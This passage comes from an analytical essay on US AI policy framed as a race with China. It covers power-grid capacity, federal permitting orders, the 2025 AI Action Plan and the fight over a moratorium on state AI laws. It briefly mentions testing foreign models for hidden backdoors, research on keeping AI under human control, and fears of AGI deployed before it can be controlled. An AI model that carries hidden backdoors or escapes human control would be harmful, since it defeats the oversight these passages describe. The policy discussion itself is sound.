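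Capacity also measures only what a plant can produce at full output. Solar panels produce nothing at night, and batteries store power without generating any. About 357 of China's 429 gigawatts were wind and solar, and most of the American additions were solar panels and batteries. Electricity generation rose by roughly 600 terawatt-hours in China in 2024 and by roughly 130 in the United States. China's increase in generation was therefore between four and five times the American one, while its increase in capacity was more than eight times as large.

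The remaining gap is very large, but most of it has little to do with AI. China uses the new power for factories, electric cars and heating, among many other things. The electricity has also not given China a lead in computing power, because the country lacks the chips to use it. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

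Power was much more of a problem for American developers than for Chinese ones. Cleanview found that the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia had grown from two years to as much as seven, and that Ohio's biggest utility had stopped taking requests. Lehane could have made this case without mentioning China, but the comparison does support a warning that if China obtained enough chips, it could run them at once, while American companies might still be waiting for a connection.

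The target of 100 gigawatts a year would supply 500 gigawatts in five years, far more than the roughly 50 that Lehane had expected AI to require in total by 2030. He wrote that the target also covered ordinary demand and the replacement of old plants, which makes it a plan for the whole American power system. Latitude Media's *OpenAI pushes the White House to invest in the grid* pointed out that reaching it would mean copying China's approach of investing in electrical technology for two decades.

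### Federal land, permits and old power plants

A developer can lose years waiting for environmental permits, a grid connection or turbines. The federal government has much more control over permits than over the other two, and both Biden and Trump used that control.

Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025. It directed the Defense and Energy departments each to find at least three sites on land they controlled, lease them to AI developers through a competitive process, and have data centers running there by the end of 2027. The order relied on the departments' existing authority over their land. Developers could save the time needed to assemble a large site, and agencies were told to speed up permitting. But leasing federal land usually requires an environmental review, which a project on private land can often avoid.

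He required developers to arrange enough new clean power to match what their data centers used, and to pay the full cost so that other customers' bills would not rise. They also had to meet security standards for the buildings and the model weights, and evaluate the national security risks of models developed there. Companies could still build on private land without accepting these terms.

Trump declared a national energy emergency on 20 January under the National Emergencies Act. The declaration, Executive Order 14156, directed agencies to use the emergency procedures in existing laws but did not itself suspend any law. In April the Interior Department adopted such procedures, saying it would cut environmental reviews of energy projects from up to a year to 14 days, and from two years to about 28 days. The procedures covered federal land and the energy sources in Trump's definition, which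 included coal, oil, gas, uranium and hydropower but not wind or solar.

On the day Trump announced Stargate, a reporter asked him whether he would rescind Biden's order on building data centers on federal land. "No, I wouldn't do that," he said, adding that it sounded like something he would like. Six months later, on 23 July 2025, he revoked it in a permitting order (Executive Order 14318). The new order kept the idea of building on federal land but dropped Biden's conditions.

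The permitting order applied to AI data centers of more than 100 megawatts and to the power plants and lines serving them. It mainly changed reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions before approving them. Trump told agencies to exempt more kinds of projects and to presume that federal funding below half of a project's cost did not trigger a review. He also told them to add projects to a federal program that tracks permit deadlines and to simplify rules under the clean air and water laws. These changes could shorten the process by a year or more for a project that needs a full federal review. They would have done little for Abilene, where Texas had approved the on-site power plant in less than a week.

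The Energy Department had meanwhile kept looking for sites. In April 2025 it listed 16, keeping Biden's target of having data centers running by the end of 2027. In July it chose four, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. The department's largest project so far is at another of the 16, the former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. In March 2026 it announced a partnership there for a ten-gigawatt data center with 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation, according to Butler Eagle's *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center* (2026).

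OpenAI's leased campus lies partly on private land and partly on cleaned-up land that the department controls (Channel Insider, *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease for 8GW Ohio AI Campus With Nvidia Backing*, 2026). Baxtel, a data center trade site, reports that Japanese money will pay for the gas plant and that the US government will own it. This is the clearest case of federal help for an OpenAI site, but the first part of the campus is not due to open until 2028, after the target date both administrations had set.

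The fastest measure was to keep old power plants open. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order a plant to run during an emergency, usually for up to 90 days at a time. Energy Secretary Chris Wright used it on 23 May 2025 to stop the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan from closing on 31 May, and on 30 May to keep two oil and gas units open at Eddystone in Pennsylvania. He kept renewing both orders. Old plants need no new turbines or grid connections, so these orders avoid the longest waits. But they only prevent a loss of capacity, and Wright justified them by the risk of regional power shortages, not by competition with China.

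Faster permitting cannot shorten the wait for equipment. Waits for the most efficient gas turbines had grown to as long as seven years, according to Cleanview, so Crusoe bought smaller turbines based on jet engines for Abilene. Grid connections were the other bottleneck. In October 2025 Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, an independent agency, to set standard rules for connecting very large users to the grid, a request Lehane welcomed in his letter. Such rules would help most data centers more than faster environmental review would, since a data center can be exempt from federal review and still need a grid connection.

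### The same rival, different conditions

Biden and Trump agreed that the United States should build AI data centers faster and that rivalry with China was a reason to do so. Sullivan named China when he presented Biden's security memorandum, which called for faster permits for AI infrastructure. When Biden signed the January order, he said he would not let America be "out-built", but that it should not sacrifice its environmental standards.

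Biden's conditions for using federal land fit one version of the race argument well. If AI is important enough to national security to justify providing the land, the government has good reason to require developers to protect model weights from Chinese spies and check what the models can do. Trump's permitting order contains no such conditions. They would have cost developers very little compared with a gigawatt data center, and they would have protected the advantage that the data centers were meant to secure.

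The clean power condition is harder to defend on the same grounds. It served Biden's climate policy but could have delayed projects where gas was the quickest source of power, as OpenAI and its partners evidently thought it was in Texas and New Mexico. Trump instead favored gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power. At the CSIS event, Lehane had said AI would clearly need wind and solar too. No developer built under Biden's conditions before Trump revoked them, so nobody knows how much delay they would have caused.

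### Demand, energy politics or China?

Commercial demand would very probably have been enough to start Stargate without the race argument, which was more useful for winning Trump's public support. OpenAI and its partners mentioned American leadership and national security when they announced the project, but the land clearing, the power plant permit and the first turbine order all came before Trump took office and before DeepSeek released R1. American technology companies planned to spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and most of them were competing with one another for the same customers.

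Biden's order owes more to the race argument. Companies were already building on private land, so demand alone did not require the government to offer federal land. Biden wanted frontier models trained in the United States under American security rules, because of a concern about rivals that was at least two years old. He also wanted jobs and clean energy, which may explain several of the order's conditions but not why he singled out frontier AI.

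Trump's campaign promises are a strong alternative to AI as an explanation for his energy measures. Before the election, he had campaigned on more drilling and cheaper energy and had promised to declare an energy emergency. AI gave him another reason to carry out these plans. His emergency order cited the power needs of "the next generation of technology", and he also connected energy to AI at the Stargate event.

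When energy politics conflicted with the race argument, Trump followed energy politics. If officials had mainly wanted to close the electricity gap with China, they would have welcomed every source that companies could connect quickly. Solar panels and batteries made up most of the new American capacity in 2024, and China had built its lead mostly with solar and wind. Yet Trump left solar and wind out of his emergency measures, and in July 2025 he signed a tax law that ended support for them early. In August his administration stopped work on Revolution Wind, a wind farm off Rhode Island that was about 80 percent complete. A judge let construction resume a month later.

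## The 2025 AI Action Plan

Trump signed his permitting order on 23 July 2025 at the launch of a much broader document, the White House's *Winning the Race* (2025), known as the AI Action Plan. It makes more than 90 recommendations to federal agencies, on subjects from power lines to orders for synthetic DNA. *Winning the Race* describes AI policy as a race from the title onward, but it rarely names China and never mentions AGI. It also recommends safety tests and research that few people would have expected from the administration that had revoked the 2023 order.

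### How the White House wrote it

Trump had asked for the plan in his January 2025 order. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Michael Kratsios runs, led the work. On 6 February it invited public comment on how to pursue the policy Trump had already chosen. The plan's stated purposes were to sustain American dominance in AI and to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies. OSTP had received more than 10,000 responses by the 15 March deadline, and NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 of them.

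Dean Ball, a senior policy adviser at OSTP, did most of the drafting. He joined in mid-April and left on 11 August, less than three weeks after the launch, according to MeriTalk. He recalled in a Statecraft interview, *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, that the text was about three-quarters of the way to its final form by late April. He had done most of his research before joining the government. A few of the public comments were extremely useful to him, especially on electricity for data centers, but the main ideas were probably in place before he read them.

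Ball spent the next two and a half months getting agencies to agree. He sent each one only the passages that concerned it, partly to prevent leaks and partly to keep officials from commenting on other agencies' passages. He also used AI to simulate their objections in advance. The agencies saw the whole plan only at the end. Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, signed the introduction.

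The launch in Washington was a live podcast called "Winning the AI Race", Fortune (2025) reported. *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Hill and Valley, a coalition of legislators and technology investors, hosted the event. The subjects of Trump's speech there included China's president and relations with China, as well as border security, coal and diversity programs, according to the official index in the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing Executive Orders at the Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2025).

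### Thirty goals without a command

The plan groups 30 goals into three pillars. Fifteen concern innovation, including fewer rules, open models, worker training, scientific research and faster adoption of AI by agencies and the armed forces. Eight concern infrastructure, such as permits, the electricity grid, chip factories and defenses against cyberattacks. The remaining seven concern diplomacy and security, including AI exports, export controls and tests for dangerous capabilities. Each goal has a short explanation and a list of actions, most with a designated lead agency.

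None of these actions is law, so a company or agency that ignores the plan breaks no law. Ball told Statecraft that he wrote a "should" document with no "shalls"; officials use "shall" for binding instructions. In *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte told its clients that the goals were nonbinding.

Ball also limited the actions to what agencies could do with their existing legal powers and budgets, so they could start without waiting for Congress. The plan sets no completion dates, and Ball said that agencies tend to carry out the parts of executive orders that have deadlines.

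The three executive orders that Trump signed at the plan's launch bind federal agencies. One speeds up permits, another creates an export program, and the third requires agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers can satisfy the neutrality rule by disclosing certain information about a model, such as its evaluations, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a January hearing.

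### Where China appears

In 23 pages of text, the authors used the word "China" twice and "Chinese" three times. The five uses fall in four places:

| Page | Subject | Contest |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Tests of Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points | Exports, since the concern is which country's models people use |
| 14 | China's rapid expansion of its electricity grid | No single contest; all four need power |
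| 20 | A heading on countering Chinese influence in international bodies | Exports, through technical standards |
| 20 | Chinese companies' attempts to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance | Exports, through technical standards |

The count understates China's importance to the plan. The plan also refers to "adversaries", "rivals" and "countries of concern", mainly when discussing chips, military AI and exports, and these terms must mean China above all. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025), an article in Lawfare, describes the policy as seeking supremacy "in the race with China". The plan never puts it that way. The passages that name China are mostly about who will set standards and supply other countries, and never about who will build AGI first.

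The AI Action Plan defines winning as having the "largest AI ecosystem," and says that whoever has it will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan compares the contest to the space race, which most Americans consider won because their astronauts reached the Moon first, but a lead in ecosystem size has no such endpoint.

The AI Action Plan called for the United States to have the world's most powerful AI systems and recommended research into entirely new kinds of AI. But it described slow adoption, particularly in large organizations, as often a bigger obstacle than the supply of models. This emphasis on adoption is closer to the Chinese State Council's AI Plus policy, published a month later, than to the US-China Commission's call for a Manhattan Project.

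The plan contains neither the multiyear contracts nor the DX rating that the Commission had proposed. The Commission wanted AGI developers to be served before other customers. Under the plan's nearest equivalent, the Pentagon would instead sign agreements with cloud companies giving the military priority access to their computers in a national emergency, even if AI companies' customers had to wait.

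### Rules, open models and exports

The plan is best known for its deregulatory recommendations. OSTP was to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hindered AI. The White House budget office would then work with agencies to revise or repeal them. The plan also proposed withholding some federal funds from states with burdensome AI laws.

OSTP issued its request in September 2025. The recommendation that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) review its past cases had a more concrete result. In December 2025 the FTC cited the plan when it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. The case had little to do with competition against China, but it shows that a nonbinding document can have legal effects when an agency wants to follow it.

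The AI Action Plan left developers to decide whether to release their models openly. It recommended giving start-ups and academics better access to computing power, in part by building on a National Science Foundation (NSF) pilot program that lends researchers computers, data and models. It also called for the Commerce Department to encourage small businesses to use open models. One reason it gave was a version of the race argument: open models could become global standards, so the leading ones should be American.

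The NSF acted on both parts of this. It announced an operations center to make the computing pilot more permanent and committed $75 million to a set of open models for science, to which Nvidia added $77 million. The Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle research institute, leads the project. The House Science Committee considered the models consistent with the plan. They may be valuable to scientists, but they were never likely to replace the Chinese models that American companies choose for price and speed.

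Exports received the strongest backing. In an order signed at the launch, Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies would propose packages of chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications, and Commerce would choose among them. The State Department and federal lenders such as the Export-Import Bank would then help the winners make deals with foreign buyers, subject to American security requirements.

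The AI Action Plan argued that if the United States did not meet foreign demand for AI, its partners would turn to rivals and come to depend on them. Selling chips, cloud services and models as a package could make that less likely, because a government that buys them together has less reason to replace one with a Chinese product. Packages would also suit the largest American companies, which can supply several of these layers themselves and easily find partners for the rest. A poorer country that only wants a cheap model may still prefer to download a Chinese one for free.

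The Commerce Department asked for public comments on the program in October 2025. In January 2026, the House Science Committee still described the program's implementation in the future tense and mentioned no completed sale. The order had formally created the program faster than a recommendation could have, but sales still depended on foreign buyers wanting the package.

### Tests, control research and DNA screening

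On security, however, America's AI Action Plan recommends that CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, work "in partnership with" developers to test frontier models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. CAISI cannot require developers to provide their models, so the tests depend on their consent.

The AI Action Plan justified the tests on the grounds that the United States was ahead, so dangers found in American models would show what adversaries could soon do. This is a good use of the race premise, because if Chinese models follow about half a year behind, testing American models could give the government roughly that long to prepare defenses. It is also a reply to people who think that testing must help China by slowing American developers.

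CAISI was also to assess adversaries' models, including for possible hidden backdoors. It had begun by the autumn of 2025, when it published a report on DeepSeek. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican chairman of the House research subcommittee, praised the report at the January hearing. CAISI later tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. Evaluation was the most fully implemented of the six actions considered here, but evaluating American models still depended on cooperation, even after Trump's June 2026 order on testing for cyberattacks.

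The AI Action Plan also acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produces a particular output. It called for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, to start a program with CAISI and the NSF on interpretability (understanding how a model works inside), control (keeping AI systems under human direction), and robustness (resisting deliberate attacks). It argued that commanders cannot easily use a system whose behavior they can't predict when lives are at stake.

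That reason is narrower than a concern about losing control of AGI, but the research would be useful for both. Kuiken had expected to confront such risks along the way, while the White House at least proposed to study them in advance. Its list of tests omits models' ability to act autonomously and does not go as far as the examples Lutnick had given for CAISI a month earlier.

The plan allocated no money for research on these problems, but it called for the next national AI research strategy to give them priority. The government had requested comments on that strategy in an April 2025 notice (Federal Register, 2025). In January 2026 the House Science Committee repeated the recommendation on interpretability and control, but its passage on the subject mentioned no new program or money. This was a slow start, since developers may need the research before their next generation of systems.

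The biosecurity recommendation is the closest thing in the plan to a new rule. AI might help someone design a dangerous DNA sequence, which they could then try to order from a commercial supplier. The plan calls for every institution that receives federal research money to use suppliers that compare orders with known hazards and check who the customer is. It also calls for this requirement to be enforced instead of relying on voluntary attestation.

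The government can impose this duty as a condition of its grants, so the recommendation has a firmer legal basis than a request for companies' cooperation. It would not cover private laboratories without federal funding. Biden used the same method in his 2023 order, in which he told agencies that fund life-science research to require grant recipients to buy from suppliers that followed a screening framework. The White House therefore proposed to tighten part of an order that it listed among Biden's "dangerous actions" in the same document.

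Tighter screening would still need technical standards. In 2024 and again in 2025, the House Science Committee approved a bill to have NIST support their development. In January 2026 the committee listed the bill and described the funding condition as a recommendation, but did not report that any agency had put the condition into effect.

### The reception

Ball expected critics to call the plan reckless, and its mostly favorable reception surprised him. The day after the plan's release, the White House collected praise for it in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). Anthropic welcomed the stronger safety testing and security coordination. It noted that many recommendations reflected its own submission, but also asked for attention to catastrophic risks and strong export controls. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, approved of CAISI's role in standards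 and testing.

Several supporters named China more readily than the plan did. Joel Kaplan of Meta wrote of "a fierce competition with China" and praised the regulatory environment the plan would create for companies like his. Omaar, who had earlier criticized Biden's use of computing thresholds, said the plan recognized that "beating China demands a comprehensive effort". Others linked AI leadership to their own causes. The National Mining Association said coal plants were essential to it, and the National Association of Realtors hoped faster permits would also help ease the housing shortage.

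Opponents thought the White House had listened too closely to such supporters. The Associated Press's *From tech podcasts to policy* (2025) described the plan as relying heavily on Silicon Valley's ideas. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, joined dozens of labor, consumer and environmental groups in publishing a rival "People's AI Action Plan". The groups objected to technology and oil lobbyists writing the rules for AI.

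The launch on Sacks's podcast, the review of FTC cases and the federal help with exports give this complaint some support. But the Action Plan omits the right to train on copyrighted works that OpenAI had asked for, and it includes screening and research that no company needed for its profits. The safety items place very little burden on developers, however, because the testing is voluntary and the screening falls on laboratories and DNA suppliers.

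Another criticism, from the Federation of American Scientists, was that the AI Action Plan neglected measurable bias in AI systems, which can harm people in health care, housing and hiring. The plan treated bias mainly as a political slant imposed by developers, and directed NIST to remove references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from its guidance on AI risks.

The most practical objection was that the plan did not say who would carry it out. Bloomberg Law's opinion article *White House's AI Action Plan Fails to Say Who Will Do the Work* (2025) credited the plan's drafters with facing hard truths about how powerful and opaque the newest systems are, but called the plan vague, contradictory and at odds with reality in important ways. The objection is a little unfair, since most actions name an agency, but it is stronger as a point about staff. Ball estimated that OSTP had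 25 or 30 people when he left, compared with the roughly 150 he had heard it had under Biden. OSTP also has no power to command other departments.

Government Executive's *Democrats question White House tech lead on how workforce churn will impact AI Action Plan* (2026) reports that Democrats asked Kratsios at the January 2026 hearing whether departures from the federal workforce would hamper the plan, and that some worried about the administration's proposed budgets. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a letter from a group skeptical of large government, also raised implementation problems and called on Congress to give such policies a lasting basis in statute. Agencies can repeal guidance or publish a test with the staff they have. Enforcing DNA screening and conducting research on AI control take more people and money, so a shortage of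 both would tend to leave the deregulatory half of the plan further along than the protective half.

### What the race argument contributed

The plan as a whole was justified by a global race, and China was the obvious competitor even where the plan did not name it. The plan's timing is weaker evidence of China's influence. Trump commissioned it three days after DeepSeek released R1, but before the release alarmed investors, and he was replacing Biden's order in any case. Concern about China and the wish for fewer rules both predated the request, and both could have influenced it.

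Motives other than the race with China would explain much of the plan. Trump already favored deregulation, fossil fuels and action against "woke" AI, and American companies wanted to sell more abroad. Biden had supported model testing and DNA screening for reasons that did not depend on a race. The tests of Chinese models and the federal effort to build an alliance around American technology are harder to explain without China.

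The race argument probably did more to hold the plan together than to produce its separate parts. Ball described the document as many people's projects pursued at once, and he advised policy writers to look for unusual coalitions. A coal association and an AI laboratory that worried about catastrophic risks could both support a plan to win the race, because each could believe its own request would help. This breadth also made the argument a poor guide to priorities, because it could justify all 30 goals, and the plan did not rank them.

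## The attempts to block state AI laws

In May 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Abiri notes that supporters warned the United States would lose the AI race to China without the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from Trump's tax and spending bill. This was the most direct test the race argument had faced in Congress, and it failed even though leading opponents of the ban also wanted to beat China. In December, Trump tried to achieve part of what the ban would have done by executive order.

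### Three ways to beat China

The Senate Commerce Committee called its hearing of 8 May 2025 "Winning the AI Race". Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman, said America had to beat China, then spent much of his opening statement on Europe, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). He presented a choice between entrepreneurial freedom and Europe's "command and control policies". He attributed the success of American technology companies to light regulation in the 1990s, including a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes, and said Biden's approach had inspired burdensome state bills.

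Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said she was also "all for winning." She worried about another Huawei, a Chinese supplier that other countries adopt and then find hard to remove. She wanted NIST to adopt common standards, as shared protocols had helped the internet grow. When she asked the witnesses whether the country needed NIST for this, the heads of the chip designer AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

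Cruz replied later that "standards" was often a code word for regulations, but he and Cantwell were partly talking about different things. Cantwell's examples were protocols, which help developers build faster by letting programs exchange data. Standards can also be tests that a model must pass before release, which may slow developers down. Cruz's example was SB 1047, a California safety bill that he said had been "overwhelmingly defeated", although the state's legislature had passed it in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed it.

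Altman objected more clearly to separate state laws than to regulation in general. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming told him that the US lead over China was down to about six months and asked what effect a patchwork of state laws would have. He said it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation" and asked for one light federal framework. But when Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said it was not.

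Some of Smith's evidence did not help Cruz. He said Microsoft usually got its state and local building permits in six to nine months, while a federal wetlands permit took 18 to 24 months. He also told the committee that "you cannot be in the game if you do nothing." Because Congress had never passed a privacy law, he said, most large American companies now followed Europe's privacy law at home.

At the end of the hearing, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" for the states or some other form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Altman wasn't sure what a learning period meant. All four witnesses liked the idea of a single federal approach, which is different from a ban on state enforcement with no federal rules to replace it.

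### The moratorium

Five days later, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved such a ban. It would have stopped state and local governments from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" for ten years. The last term also covers older software, such as programs that score job or loan applications. States could still have passed such laws, but the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* points out that they would have had little reason to do so if they could not enforce them.

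The House passed the whole bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. This version limited the ban to AI in interstate commerce and exempted state laws with criminal penalties, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The moratorium was in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority. Senate rules exclude from such bills any provision that has no real effect on the budget. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio supported the ban but doubted that it would survive these rules, according to Fortune (2025). On 5 June, Cruz's committee therefore published a version that made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money. The money came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays states to extend internet service, and the bill added $500 million to it, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big,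 Beautiful Bill'*.

The new version fit the Senate's rules but drew more opposition to the moratorium. A rural state with no interest in regulating AI had little to lose under the House's text, but now any state that wanted the money had to consider what it would give up to get it.

### Why Republicans broke away

According to Axios (2025), senators from Cruz's own party objected that their states already had valuable AI laws and that the pause put popular internet grants at risk. The most important of them was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state is home to much of the country-music industry and had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

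Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and to exempt laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, as long as those laws did not unduly burden AI. She abandoned the deal a day later, saying that Congress should not block state protections before passing its own, such as a law on children's safety online.

Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had also asked congressional leaders to remove the moratorium. They praised the rest of Trump's bill but wanted to keep the power to protect their residents. More than 260 state legislators sent their own letter, according to MeriTalk.

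The Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025) records that the Senate adopted Blackburn's amendment at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it. The margin exaggerates opposition to the moratorium, because Cruz himself voted to remove it once his compromise had collapsed. An earlier vote on the five-year version might have been close.

These Republicans could oppose the moratorium without denying that China was a serious rival, because they gave more weight to children, musicians, broadband and the powers of their states. Cantwell, who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, even used the race argument to support it. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, she said the result would let Congress write a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership".

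### What Trump's order could do

The AI Action Plan soon revived the idea by proposing to withhold some federal funds from states with restrictive AI laws. In September, Representative Michael Baumgartner of Washington introduced the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), which included another temporary moratorium. Congress passed neither that bill nor a preemption clause that House leaders considered adding to the annual defense bill.

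On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. At the signing he said "There's only going to be one winner here", and that it would probably be the United States or China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). He added that "right now, we're winning by a lot". At least 38 states had AI laws by then, so by Trump's own account these laws had not ended the country's lead. He also said companies could forget about building if they needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states". This describes data center permits better than it describes most state AI laws, which require disclosures or forbid particular uses.

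A president cannot repeal a state law. Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, but an executive order is an instruction to federal officials. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the order with the Airline Deregulation Act, in which Congress itself barred states from regulating fares and routes. Trump had no such statute for AI, so he used the powers he had:

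- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general had 30 days to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. It can argue that a law interferes with interstate commerce, conflicts with an existing federal law or violates the Constitution. The state law stays in force unless a judge agrees.
- **A list of targets.** The Commerce Department had to review state laws and refer those it found too burdensome to the task force.
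- **Money.** States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to BEAD funds meant for purposes other than building networks. This revived the Senate's condition without the Senate, and a state could challenge it by arguing that only Congress may attach such conditions.
- **A federal standard.** Trump's advisers were to draft a law for Congress to pass, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain when existing consumer law overrides state AI rules.

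A legislature that expects a federal lawsuit or the loss of a grant may weaken or drop a bill before any court rules. This effect is hard to measure because bills fail for many reasons.

### Courts and Congress in 2026

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force on 9 January 2026. In April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block a 2024 Colorado law that required developers and users of "high-risk" AI to guard against discrimination in hiring, health care and similar decisions. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, making it the task force's first prominent case. The department argued that the law itself compelled and authorized discrimination by race and sex, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). That claim comes from a domestic argument about diversity policies and does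 not depend on competition with China.

No court decided the lawsuit over Colorado's AI law. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The lawsuit may have hurried the legislature, but Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, and Colorado had already postponed it in 2025, before Trump's order.

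xAI did worse in Minnesota, where it acted without the Justice Department. The state had banned tools that make realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on free-speech grounds five days before the ban took effect. A federal judge refused to block it, partly because the company had waited almost three months, and xAI appealed in September (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The judge found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored the state, Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported.

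On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. By late November the statement was still a proposal, and neither it nor the task force had led to a ruling striking down a state AI law.

In March the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June two House members, one from each party, published a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, it would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws aimed at the development of models (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

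The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from adding new duties for developers in only three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children and regulate companies that use AI. On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a floor, so that stricter state laws would survive. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves her chances there, but a floor would not give companies the uniform rules they wanted from preemption.

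### Whether deregulation makes a country safer

Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* appeared a month after the Senate vote. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, and treats the moratorium as the high point of that belief. He accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race, and asks whether giving up oversight makes the competing countries more secure.

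Abiri argues that each country becomes less secure. One drops its safeguards to gain speed, but its lead lasts only months because AI methods and models spread easily. Its rival then drops its safeguards too, and both are left with powerful, poorly tested systems that criminals and hostile states can also use. Abiri expects the damage to come first from cyberattacks and mass disinformation, then from easier access to biological weapons, and eventually from AGI that its makers deploy before they can control it.

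How well this argument holds depends on how much the rules slow developers. If they barely do, as Abiri believes, a country should keep them whatever its rival does. If they slow developers a lot and a short lead is decisive, each government has a reason to deregulate even though both would be safer if neither did. There is also no good example so far of the two countries deregulating together. China kept its security assessments for public AI services while Congress was debating the moratorium, so the United States would have been deregulating alone.

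The best reply to Abiri is specific to state laws and does not depend on China. If twenty states each required developers to describe the same risk in a different form, Microsoft could hire enough lawyers to comply, but a company of ten people could not, and the extra forms would make nobody safer. Moreno argued this more simply when he told Fortune that AI "doesn't understand state borders". The number of state laws gives the argument some support. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of one state AI law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. In mid-2025, Reason counted nearly 100 laws and almost 1,000 pending proposals.

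Colorado's original law only partly supports the reply. It required businesses that used high-risk AI to carry out annual impact assessments and keep a risk-management policy, but a business with fewer than 50 employees could avoid both if it did not train the system on its own data and met some other conditions. That exemption did not cover companies that developed such systems, which had to disclose how they assessed and reduced the risk of discrimination. Colorado later rewrote the law without a national ban. Minnesota's law gives the reply little support, since a small developer can comply by not offering a tool that digitally undresses people in photographs. The moratorium would have suspended both laws. The House's exemption for criminal penalties would probably not have protected Minnesota's ban, which the state enforces with fines.

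Abiri's argument applies only loosely to these two laws, because neither would stop anyone from building a biological weapon or losing control of an AGI. It applies much better to California's SB 53, which Newsom signed three months after the Senate vote. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It places almost no burden on small companies, so the patchwork argument is weak against it until other states write conflicting versions. The moratorium would have blocked SB 53 until 2035, long after Aschenbrenner expected the race to AGI to be over.

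The states also showed little sign of hostility to AI. Migineishvili and colleagues read all 18 reports that state AI committees had published and found that the reports stressed benefits over risks and often treated the risks briefly. The evidence therefore favors a single federal rule for frontier developers that leaves state laws on other subjects in place. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this, whereas the moratorium would have removed the state rules and put nothing in their place.

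### Was it about China?

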